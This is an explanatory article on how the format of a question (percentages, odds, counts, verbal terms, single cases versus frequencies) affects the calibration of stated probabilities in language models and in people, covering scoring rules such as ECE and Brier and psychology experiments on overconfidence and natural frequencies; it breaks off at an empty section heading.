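# Does the way a question is framed change how well language models' stated probabilities are calibrated?

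## Stated probabilities and how they are scored

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can express how likely something is. For example, a model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia may add that it is 90% sure. That 90% is a stated probability, meaning a probability that a person or model gives in an answer, as a number or in words. Papers on models usually call it verbalized confidence.

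A user can ask a model to state a probability as a percentage, as odds, or in words such as "probably". Psychologists have found that this choice changes how accurate and consistent people's probabilities are. It is hard to judge whether it does the same to models without first settling what the probability refers to and what would make it good, because a set of probabilities can do well by one standard and very badly by another.

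### What the model prints and what it computes

A model also produces probabilities that never appear in its text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step its output layer gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these together gives the token probability of a whole answer. For a question $Q$ and an answer made of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$:

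$$P(\text{answer}) = P(a_1 \text{ after } Q) \times P(a_2 \text{ after } Q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_n \text{ after } Q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

If "Canberra" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability is their product, 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is about 0.85.

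Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, pointed out that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability between them, so each can have a low probability even if the model always names the same city. This is one good reason not to treat the token probability as the model's real confidence and the printed 90% as a report of it.

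Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, make a different objection, using a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model rewarded for guessing correctly should answer "heads" every time, so its token probability for "heads" should approach 1, but its stated probability of heads should still be 60%. They argue that it is therefore a category error to call the gap between token probability and accuracy a calibration failure. That seems too sweeping for models trained only on raw text. The token probabilities of these models match their accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The match gets worse after developers train the models to follow instructions and please users, and the coin argument applies to those models.

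Token probabilities also change with the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. An answer therefore has no single token probability to compare with its stated probability.

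The printed number is itself made of tokens, so the probabilities of its digits can be confused with the probability it states. Suppose a model has written "0." and its next digit is 8 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3. It will most likely print 0.8, which is then its stated probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an alternative that averages over the possible digits, counting each at the midpoint of its range (0.85 for an 8, 0.95 for a 9), which gives 0.88 here.

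### "How sure are you?" and "Will it happen?"

A stated probability can be about the model's own answer or about an event in the world. For a yes-or-no question, it is easy to convert one to the other. If a model answers "no" to "Will it rain tomorrow?" with 80% confidence, it has given rain a probability of 20%. For an open question, confidence in one answer doesn't determine the probability of each alternative. If a model answers "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" with 80% confidence, the remaining 20% could be divided in any way among Sydney, Melbourne and all other answers.

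The sensible range also differs. Confidence in a choice between two options should be at least 50%, since below that the other option would be the better pick, while the probability of an event can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The right level of confidence in an answer also depends on who is answering. Lin and colleagues noted that GPT-3, the OpenAI model they trained, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at multiplying small numbers. A model that copied human expressions of confidence would therefore misjudge its own accuracy on both tasks. For outside events, a model can be misled by the difference between what happens and what people write down. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

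### One probability in five formats

The response format is the form in which the probability must come.

| Format | Example | Conversion to a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 0.8 | none needed |
| Percentage | 80% | 80 ÷ 100 |
| Odds | 4 to 1 on | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) |
| Count | 8 in 10 | 8 ÷ 10 |
| Word | "likely" | only by convention |

In bookmakers' terms, "4 to 1 on" means four chances in favor to one against, a probability of 0.8, while "4 to 1 against" means a probability of 0.2. In general, a probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$ to 1 in favor.

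The same probability can be written as a decimal, a percentage, odds or a count, and evaluation software sometimes relies on this equivalence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses a program that accepts "75%", "0.75" and "75 out of 100" as the same kind of answer. Stating a probability in one format can still be a different task from stating it in another. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 is a small change as a decimal, but it moves the odds from 9:1 to 99:1. A model that tends to pick round numbers will also state different probabilities on different scales.

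"Likely" covers a range of probabilities, so it is not equivalent to any of these. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) uses about twenty expressions, including "likely", "highly likely", "probable", "better than even" and "very good chance", and ordinary usage doesn't sharply separate those with similar meanings. To score a word, somebody has to assign it a number. Lin and colleagues gave their model five confidence words, let each stand for an interval 0.2 wide, and scored it at the midpoint. With such intervals, claims at 0.61 and 0.79 can get the same word and both count as 0.7. This loses detail and makes the score depend partly on how the researcher converts words to numbers.

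### One case or many

A single-event question is about one case, such as "How likely is it that this answer is correct?", while a frequency question is about a group of cases, such as "How many of these ten answers are correct?" This difference is easy to confuse with the format of the reply, because "8 in 10" can also answer a question about one case.

Addition links the two. If $p_i$ is the probability that answer $i$ is correct, the expected number of correct answers among $n$ is

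$$E[\text{number correct}] = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

Someone who gives a probability of 0.9 to each of five answers and 0.6 to each of another five should expect 7.5 to be correct, which is the sum of the probabilities. If they are then asked how many they got right, 7 or 8 would be consistent with those probabilities, while 5 would be too low. The expected number correct equals this sum even when whether one answer is correct depends on whether another is, so researchers can use it to check people's estimates of their total score against their confidence in each answer.

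It checks only averages. If ten answers are all right when one assumption holds and all wrong when it doesn't, and the assumption holds with probability 0.9, the expected number of right answers is 9, but the actual number will be 10 or 0. Someone who replies "ten" has correctly given the most likely count, so an experiment has to specify whether the question is about the expected count or the most likely one. A count also gives less information than a probability for each answer, because "7 or 8 of these are right" doesn't show which ones are wrong.

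People may also draw on different evidence for the two questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, describe this using reference classes, the sets of similar cases from which a frequency comes. Their German participants judged which of two cities was larger. They proposed that confidence in one such answer draws on what the person knows about German cities, such as that bigger cities tend to have a team in the top soccer league, while an estimate of how many answers were right draws on past experience with quizzes. A person's average confidence and estimated number of right answers need not agree, and often they don't. In *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) tested 213 Swedish adults, who were on average 70% confident across 100 questions but then guessed that they had got 51 right.

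Gigerenzer and colleagues raise the frequentist objection to calling this mismatch an error. On this view, probability concerns long-run frequencies and doesn't apply to one answer to one question, so the comparison is invalid. A strict frequentist can dismiss the mismatch on these grounds, but anyone who treats 70% for a single answer as a probability can't, because the probabilities of the single answers add up to the expected number of correct answers.

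### Scoring ten answers

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of the claims given 80%, about 80% should be true:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones, whatever their average level.

Of the ten answers described earlier, four of the five given a probability of 0.9 are correct, as are two of the five given 0.6. The average stated probability is 0.75, but the fraction correct is 0.6, so the stated probabilities are overconfident by 0.15 on average.

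Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into groups, or bins, $B_m$ with similar stated probabilities and averages the gap between accuracy and stated probability, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average stated probability}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The gaps are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.2, each with half the weight, so ECE is 0.15.

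The Brier score skips the grouping. It takes each stated probability, subtracts the outcome $y_i$ (1 if correct, 0 if not), squares the difference and averages:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The 0.9 group contributes 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85. The 0.6 group contributes 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. Dividing the total, 2.25, by ten gives 0.225. Lower is better for both measures.

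A forecaster who knows only that 60% of such answers are right, and says 0.6 every time, is perfectly calibrated. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) calls this kind of calibration "degenerate", and the constant forecast doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. A better fix is recalibration, which uses a correction fitted on past outcomes to map the stated probabilities to better calibrated ones. Here it would turn 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4.

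| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Recalibrated (0.8 and 0.4) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

AUROC, in the last column, is a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, recalibration does not change it here.

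By ECE the constant forecaster beats the original. By Brier score it loses. The reason is that the Brier score contains both qualities, as the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes explicit. With $w_k$ the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ their stated probability, $q_k$ their accuracy and $\bar{y}$ the overall accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

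For the original forecaster that is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The constant forecaster gets 0 − 0 + 0.24.

Improving calibration can unintentionally reduce accuracy. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a recalibration method for programs that sort photographs into 100 classes. The method had looked excellent on calibration error. It cut miscalibration by more than 90%, but it also lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score.

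The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 for saying 0.8, and a worse score of 0.20 for rounding up to certainty. Any other number also does worse than 0.8. ECE lacks this property, since a forecaster can reduce it to zero by stating their average accuracy for every claim.

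ECE is also unreliable in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 0.9 to five answers, the share correct can be 80% or 100% but never 90%, so the measured gap will be at least 0.1. This error shrinks with thousands of answers, though the result still depends on where the researcher draws the bins. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an ECE of 0.561 for stated probabilities on exam questions in African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two ECEs were about equal.

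### Coherence

Coherence, unlike calibration and discrimination, can be checked without knowing outcomes. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and "A and B" can never be more likely than A alone.

Suppose it rains on six days out of ten. A forecaster who says 95% rain and 5% dry every morning is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 100%, but badly calibrated, because each is off by 35 percentage points. A second forecaster says 60% rain every morning and, when asked separately about the chance of a dry day, says 20% on the first five days and 60% on the last five. If one of the first five days and three of the last five are dry, this forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because each stated probability matches how often the event happened. But the forecasts are incoherent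 on all ten days, because rain and dry add up to 80% on each of the first five days and 120% on each of the last five.

People can be nearly calibrated and still give probabilities that contradict each other. In the Swedish study, participants' confidence averaged 70% and 67% of their answers were correct, so they were only slightly overconfident. But when Winman and colleagues joined pairs of the same geography statements with "and", participants rated the combination more probable than at least one of its parts half the time. The most numerate quarter showed almost no overconfidence but still made this error often.

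Some kinds of incoherence guarantee miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in each option of multiple-choice questions with four options and one correct answer. The four figures should total 100%. When the option appeared as the model's own answer, the average total was roughly 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Average confidence per option was therefore about 50% to 79%, although only 25% of the options were correct.

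## Experiments on people: one case or many

In the Swedish study by Winman and colleagues, people's confidence in single answers was much closer to their real accuracy than their estimates of how many answers they had got right. This counts against a popular idea in psychology, that people handle uncertainty better when they think about many cases than about one.

The idea combines three claims. The first, about calibration, is that people judge their own accuracy better if they estimate how many answers they got right. The second, about calculation, is that people are more likely to work out a probability correctly if the statistics they are given are counts. The third, about coherence, is that people who count cases are less likely to rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. Each claim needs its own evidence because, for example, a doctor who correctly works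 out a patient's risk from published figures may still be far too sure of her own diagnoses.

### Confidence and guessed scores

Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the calibration claim by asking the same people both questions. In their first experiment, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 350 two-option questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 people and used every possible pair, so they could not favor tricky ones. Students marked their confidence after each answer, on a scale from 50% to 100%, and after every 50 questions they estimated how many of the 50 they had got right.

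The second experiment used 97 new students and a new random draw of cities. This time the researchers told the students explicitly that, of the answers they were X% confident in, X% should be correct.

| Experiment and questions | Answers correct | Mean confidence | Guessed score, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | about 50% |
| First, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | about 53% |
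| Second, general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | 52.0% |
| Second, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | 63.5% |

The guessed score was closer to actual accuracy on general knowledge questions. In the first experiment, it was only about 2 points too low, while confidence was 14 points too high. The result reversed on the random city pairs, where confidence was within a point of accuracy and the guessed score was about 18 points too low. One student got 40 of the first 50 city questions right and guessed 28. Anyone who cites this study for the claim that people are overconfident about single answers but realistic about counts is leaving out the city results.

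Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted both results. In their theory, someone who can't remember the populations of two cities relies on the most reliable cue that distinguishes them, such as having a team in the top soccer league. This cue was right 91% of the time among large West German cities, so a person who has learned that rate from experience will be about 91% confident and, on random pairs, right about as often. But quiz writers select their pairs, and they favor questions such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it's Rome). On such questions, people are just as confident but are right less often.

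People base their guessed score on a different reference class, earlier quizzes. Those quizzes usually contain misleading questions, so people expect a mediocre score, which is realistic for another ordinary quiz but too low for questions about randomly chosen cities. So the theory doesn't imply that guessed scores are generally better calibrated than confidence in single answers. Either judgment can go wrong if the questions aren't typical of the cases the person has in mind.

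The averages could also reflect habit. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 19 points from the general knowledge questions to the city questions, but confidence rose by only 4 and the guessed score by about 3. People who habitually say 70% for a single answer and "about half" for a total would produce nearly the same pattern, and they would look well calibrated whenever their accuracy happened to be close to those answers.

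In the same experiment, two kinds of frequency question about the same answers gave results 12 points apart. After each block of 50 questions, the students guessed their score, and these guesses averaged about 53%. After all 350 questions, they estimated what percentage of their answers at each confidence level were correct. For answers they had marked as 100% certain, they estimated 93%, and the true figure was 88.8%. Across all levels, these estimates imply that 65% of their answers were right, close to the true 69%.

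The second experiment also tested whether people use a count scale differently from a percentage scale. Some students guessed their score after every 50 questions, others after every 10, 5 or 2. The gap between confidence and guessed score shrank when students guessed more often, from 19 points to 7 on general knowledge and from 16 to 3 on cities. If the scale were responsible, the gap should have stayed the same. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the change to people still remembering, after only two questions, how sure they felt and using that to guess the score.

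Most students in the second experiment also estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100%" answers were correct, despite the instruction. When the researchers pointed this out, most of them explained that they had been certain each time, and that they knew some answers would turn out wrong but didn't know which ones to mark down. They were being sensible about their own fallibility, but they were also admitting that some of the 100%s should have been lower.

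### Is it the count or the evidence?

Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, argued that people answer the two questions differently because they use different evidence for each, and that asking for a count makes no difference in itself. To test this, they held the evidence constant. First, 206 Stanford students rated their own personalities and answered 78 questions about their habits and preferred occupations, such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Then 39 other students saw a personality profile, for example "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted the answers. Half predicted the answers of one randomly chosen student with that profile and stated the probability that they were right. The other half predicted what most students with that profile had answered and estimated the percentage who had answered that way.

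The correct number is the same for both groups, because if 60% of the students with a profile enjoy gambling, there is a 60% chance that a randomly chosen one does. The two groups gave practically the same numbers. Their answers differed at the 10% significance level on only 8 of the 78 questions for one profile and 10 of the 78 for the other, and chance would produce about 8. Both groups were heavily overconfident, with a mean judgment of 72% against an accuracy of 60%. The sample was small, but a repeat in Tel Aviv with 86 people gave much the same result, with 77% confidence and 57% accuracy.

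Asking for percentages didn't make people use background frequencies well either. A separate group, who saw no profile, guessed how common each answer was among students in general. Their guesses matched the real answers better than the predictions of people who had the profile did.

This is good evidence that the form of the question doesn't produce the gap between confidence and guessed score. It is much weaker evidence against Gigerenzer's explanation of the gap. Brenner and colleagues quote an example from the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky that nearly restates the theory of two reference classes. In it, a sportscaster predicts a single game by comparing the two teams, but estimates how many games he will predict correctly from his past experience and the difficulty of the task.

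The main disagreement is over whether people are overconfident when nobody has picked the questions to be hard. Gigerenzer's theory predicts that they aren't. Brenner and colleagues cite an experiment by Griffin and Tversky in which people compared randomly chosen American states. On population, their confidence was 75% and their accuracy 68%, and they were more overconfident on harder topics. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Daniel Kahneman and Tversky repeated the argument that Griffin and Tversky had drawn from such results. The Konstanz students got 72% of the city questions right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so difficulty, rather than reference classes, could explain the difference in overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky also objected more broadly that judgments of frequency have "large and systematic biases" too.

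Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never claimed otherwise, and that his theory specifies when frequency judgments will be wrong. He is plainly right about the 1991 paper, which predicted that people would underestimate their scores on the city questions and found that they did. But Brenner and colleagues could also quote another 1991 article, in which he wrote that the switch to frequencies "made the subjects' 'overconfidence bias' disappear". The overconfidence did disappear, but on the city questions large underestimation replaced it. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, a review of the philosophical side of the dispute, also finds his position less extreme than his opponents had said. On its reading, he doesn't deny that there are standards for judging single cases, but objects to researchers who take particular standards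 for granted.

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) gives the best reply on the question of difficulty. It collected results from 95 sets of ordinary general-knowledge questions and 35 sets of questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the ordinary sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Among hard sets of equal difficulty, on which people got 65% right, overconfidence was 10 points for the ordinary sets and 5 for the random ones. Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole difference, but the 5 points of overconfidence on the random sets are still more than the zero the theory predicts.

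Juslin and colleagues attribute much of that remainder to the way overconfidence is measured. On a scale that starts at 50%, someone who gets half the answers right can't come out underconfident, and someone who gets everything right can't come out overconfident. Random errors in using the scale will therefore make people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the raw data for random sets, the estimated overconfidence for a set with 50% correct answers was about 12 points. After two corrections for such artifacts, which the researchers could apply only to data from their own laboratory, the estimate was 3 points. They warn that each added correction brings more assumptions, which seems right, and the exact figure is not very reliable.

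The confidence-frequency effect, which is what Gigerenzer and colleagues called the gap between confidence and guessed score, still holds. Brenner and colleagues list several replications and credit the first report to the psychologist Ruth May. In May's study of students' knowledge of psychology, confidence was 81%, accuracy 72% and the guessed score 63%, so confidence was 9 points too high and the guessed score 9 points too low. But counting does not reliably make people better calibrated. Guessed scores are lower than confidence, and whether lower is better depends on how hard the questions are.

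### A medical test in two formats

The calculation claim is about how well people combine figures when a problem gives them all the ones they need, not how well they know themselves. Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease?

Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

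$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} = \frac{0.008}{0.008 + 0.095} \approx 0.078$$

The reader has to subtract 1% from 100%, do two multiplications, add the products and divide. They also have to realize that these steps are necessary, which is probably harder.

Natural frequencies are counts that come from following one population through the test. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces a version that Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage used in 1995. Of 1,000 people, 10 are sick, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 95 test positive. So 103 people test positive, and 8 of them are sick:

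$$P(\text{sick} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{8}{8 + 95} = \frac{8}{103} \approx 0.078$$

The reader needs only one addition and one division, because the multiplication is already done. The 8 is 80% of 1% of 1,000, so it already accounts for how rare the disease is, and the reader can ignore the 1% and still get the right answer.

Counts don't always have this advantage. Researchers call counts normalized when each is given out of its own round total: 10 in 1,000 people are sick, 800 in 1,000 sick people test positive, and 96 in 1,000 healthy people test positive. A reader who treats these like natural frequencies will compute 800 ÷ (800 + 96) and conclude that a positive result means an 89% chance of disease. The true figure is under 8%, because the calculation ignores how rare the disease is. This mistake is as easy to make with normalized counts as with percentages.

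In their 1995 experiments, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that stating problems in natural frequencies roughly tripled the share of answers that followed Bayes's rule, to about half. According to Gigerenzer, relative frequencies didn't help, because they require the same steps as probabilities. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) extended the finding beyond problems with a single yes-or-no clue and two hypotheses.

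Later results were less impressive. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented a meta-analysis of twenty years of this research. The full version, published in 2017, found that about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Results varied widely between experiments. In one, almost 90% of highly numerate university students solved a short problem about red and green apples, while in another, on screening for Down syndrome, none of the midwives answered correctly.

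### How much of this is wording?

The natural-frequency version of a problem usually differs from the percentage version in wording as well as numbers. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, examined this in seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. They reworded medical problems from earlier research without changing the figures. For example, in the original Down syndrome problem, "12 of every 15 such women" would test positive. The new version spelled out who the 12 and the 15 were and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a hint that the reader should add.

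| Format and wording | Correct, experiment 1 | Correct, experiment 6 | Correct, experiment 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-event probability | 3.4% | not tested | 0.5% |
| Natural frequencies, usual wording | 1.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Natural frequencies, improved wording | 11.2% | 22.7% | 13.4% |
| Normalized frequencies, improved wording | not tested | 4.3% | not tested |

Natural frequencies had no detectable effect with the usual wording in the first experiment, but they helped in every experiment when the wording was improved. In experiment 5, rewriting only the question raised correct answers from 2% to 6%, rewriting only the information raised them to 11%, and rewriting both raised them to 21%.

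Wording does not explain everything, because the way the counts fit together matters even when the text is equally clear. In Experiment 6, the natural-frequency and normalized-frequency problems both had the improved wording, and people were about five times as likely to solve the natural version. However, none of the seven experiments used the improved wording for a problem in single-event probabilities, so they do not provide the comparison most people care about, between counts and percentages in equally good prose.

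Sirota and colleagues accepted only the exact answer as correct, and their first experiment shows why. The right answer was 95 out of 5,045, or about 1.9%. Among people who read natural frequencies in the usual wording, 84 gave an answer between 1% and 2%, but at least 70 of them had ignored the test and repeated the 1% rate of the disease. The typical error in this group was about 1 percentage point, compared with 53 points among people who read percentages, although almost nobody in either group had reasoned correctly. A researcher who measured only the size of the error would have found a large benefit from natural frequencies in this group, even though they hadn't improved its reasoning.

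*Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, compares the two main explanations of why natural frequencies help. The ecological explanation is that the human mind evolved to process natural frequencies easily, because people met information as a series of cases long before anyone invented percentages. The nested-sets explanation is that natural frequencies make it easy to see that one group lies inside another. For example, the 8 sick people with positive results are part of the 103 people with positive results, so the answer is 8 divided by 103.

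Both explanations predict that normalized counts will fail, so experiment 6 can't show which is right. A better test is to keep the nesting and drop the frequencies. For instance, a problem can state that one person has 10 chances in 1,000 of being sick, and that 8 of those 10 chances go with a positive test. Sirota and colleagues recount that Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez found in 2001 that such "chances" can help as much as natural frequencies, even though the problem is about a single person. A defender of the ecological explanation could argue that people silently turn the chances into cases. That may be so, but it would mean that a problem can help without being about many people, as long as its numbers are easy to imagine as cases.

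### Linda, and a hundred women like her

The best-known test of coherence is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read a description that suggests Linda is a feminist, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% choose the second option. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

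In a frequency version, people estimate how many of 100 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The error rate drops to 20% or less in experiments that Gigerenzer cites. He acknowledges that Tversky and Kahneman had themselves discovered that frequencies reduce this error, but complains that they hardly discussed it.

Gigerenzer also doubts that the original answer is always an error. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and in studies he cites, some 20% to 50% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. People who read it that way break no rule of probability by choosing the combination. Many of the 85% may therefore not have made an error, though on his own figures some probably did. The frequency version may also work partly by making the question clearer,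 since "how many of 100" is hard to misread as "how plausible".

Kahneman and Tversky had a counterexample in which the question was already about frequencies. People estimated how many seven-letter words in a text end in "-ing", or how many have "n" as their second-to-last letter. Every "-ing" word has "n" in that position, but people gave higher estimates for "-ing" words, presumably because those words come to mind more easily. Gigerenzer replied that the effect seems to depend on separating the two questions with other tasks, and so isn't an inconsistency. That defense is weak, because someone who gives the higher number to "-ing" words holds two estimates that can't both be right, however long the break between them. If different people answered the two questions, no individual was inconsistent, but at least one group's average was wrong.

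The counterexample does fit the nested-sets explanation. People who compare tellers with feminist tellers among the same 100 women can see that the second group is part of the first. But people asked only about "-ing" words have no larger group to compare them with, even when they answer with a number of words.

William Neace and colleagues (2008) tested this more directly in *Frequency Formats, Probability Formats, or Problem Structure?*. They pointed out that earlier frequency versions of conjunction problems had stated a reference class, such as 100 women like Linda, while the probability versions hadn't. In five experiments, they separated the effects of question format and reference class. Stating a reference class reduced conjunction errors whether the question asked for a probability or a frequency, and frequencies helped only when the problem stated a reference class. Once they controlled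 for the reference class, the frequency format did no better than the probability format.

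## Experiments on people: odds, intervals and words

On a percentage scale, someone who is nearly certain will usually say 99% or 100%, and 99.99% looks fussy. Odds have no upper limit, and a person can write 10,000 to 1 or a million to 1 about as easily as 100 to 1. The format therefore makes it easy to state extreme confidence, whether or not it is justified.

### A million to one

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and then asked for the odds that they were right.

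| Stated odds of being right | Same odds as a probability | Answers correct | Odds that fit the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% | 9 to 1 |

When people gave odds of a million to one that they were right, they should have been wrong once in a million answers, but they were wrong once in ten. Almost a quarter of their answers came with odds above 100 to 1. The odds were far too high, though they did carry some information, because accuracy rose along with them.

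To test whether people simply misunderstood odds, the researchers gave another group a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration, along with a chart for converting odds to probabilities. This helped somewhat, but people were still much too sure. They were also willing to bet money on their answers, so they meant the high odds they gave.

It would be wrong to conclude that odds create overconfidence. The Konstanz students who used percentages were also wrong on about 11% of the answers they had marked as 100% certain. Odds give overconfidence more room, and how much this matters depends on the score. Take a set of answers that are right 90% of the time. If the stated probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%, the calibration gap grows from 9 to 10 percentage points and the Brier score goes from 0.098 to 0.100, which is hardly a change. The log score is harsher. It averages the negative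 logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what turned out to be true:

$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome } i)$$

Lower is better, and on the same answers it nearly triples, from 0.47 to 1.38. A researcher who compares odds with percentages using only ECE and Brier scores could miss the main effect of using odds.

### The chance of extinction

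The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger difference between formats. In 2022 it ran a tournament on catastrophic risks for experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. For comparison, it also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The Institute reported that the graduates' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts.

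In a follow-up, the Institute asked people from the same sample again, after showing them ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". This format is strictly a count, but for tiny risks it is practically the same as odds. The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

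We can't attribute the whole drop to the format, because the examples changed too. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described a further test in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the Institute removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. That looks like anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new examples as a hint that their first answer had been too high. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give some people the same examples as percentages and others the "1 in X" blank with no examples.

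My best guess is that the explanation has to do with words, and Karger's own anecdote suggests the same. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at maybe 15%.

He told that story to show that clever people can be badly calibrated on unlikely events. The story also suggests that some people start from a feeling such as "very unlikely" and then look for a number that sounds right on the scale they are given. That number might be 2% on a percentage scale, or one in many millions after a list of lightning deaths and presidents.

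Nobody can score either answer, since the outcome isn't known, so the result shows that people's stated probabilities of extinction are unstable but not which format is better. The causes-of-death experiment is a reason to distrust a figure as extreme as 1 in 15 million, but the 5% may be no better if, as Karger suspects, many people don't really distinguish 5% from one in a million.

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, wrote that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once asked about them, so asking changes the estimate. They proposed asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as the risk of being struck by lightning. Karger also suggested practicing on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings, where researchers can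 check which question format gives more accurate answers.

### Producing an interval and judging one

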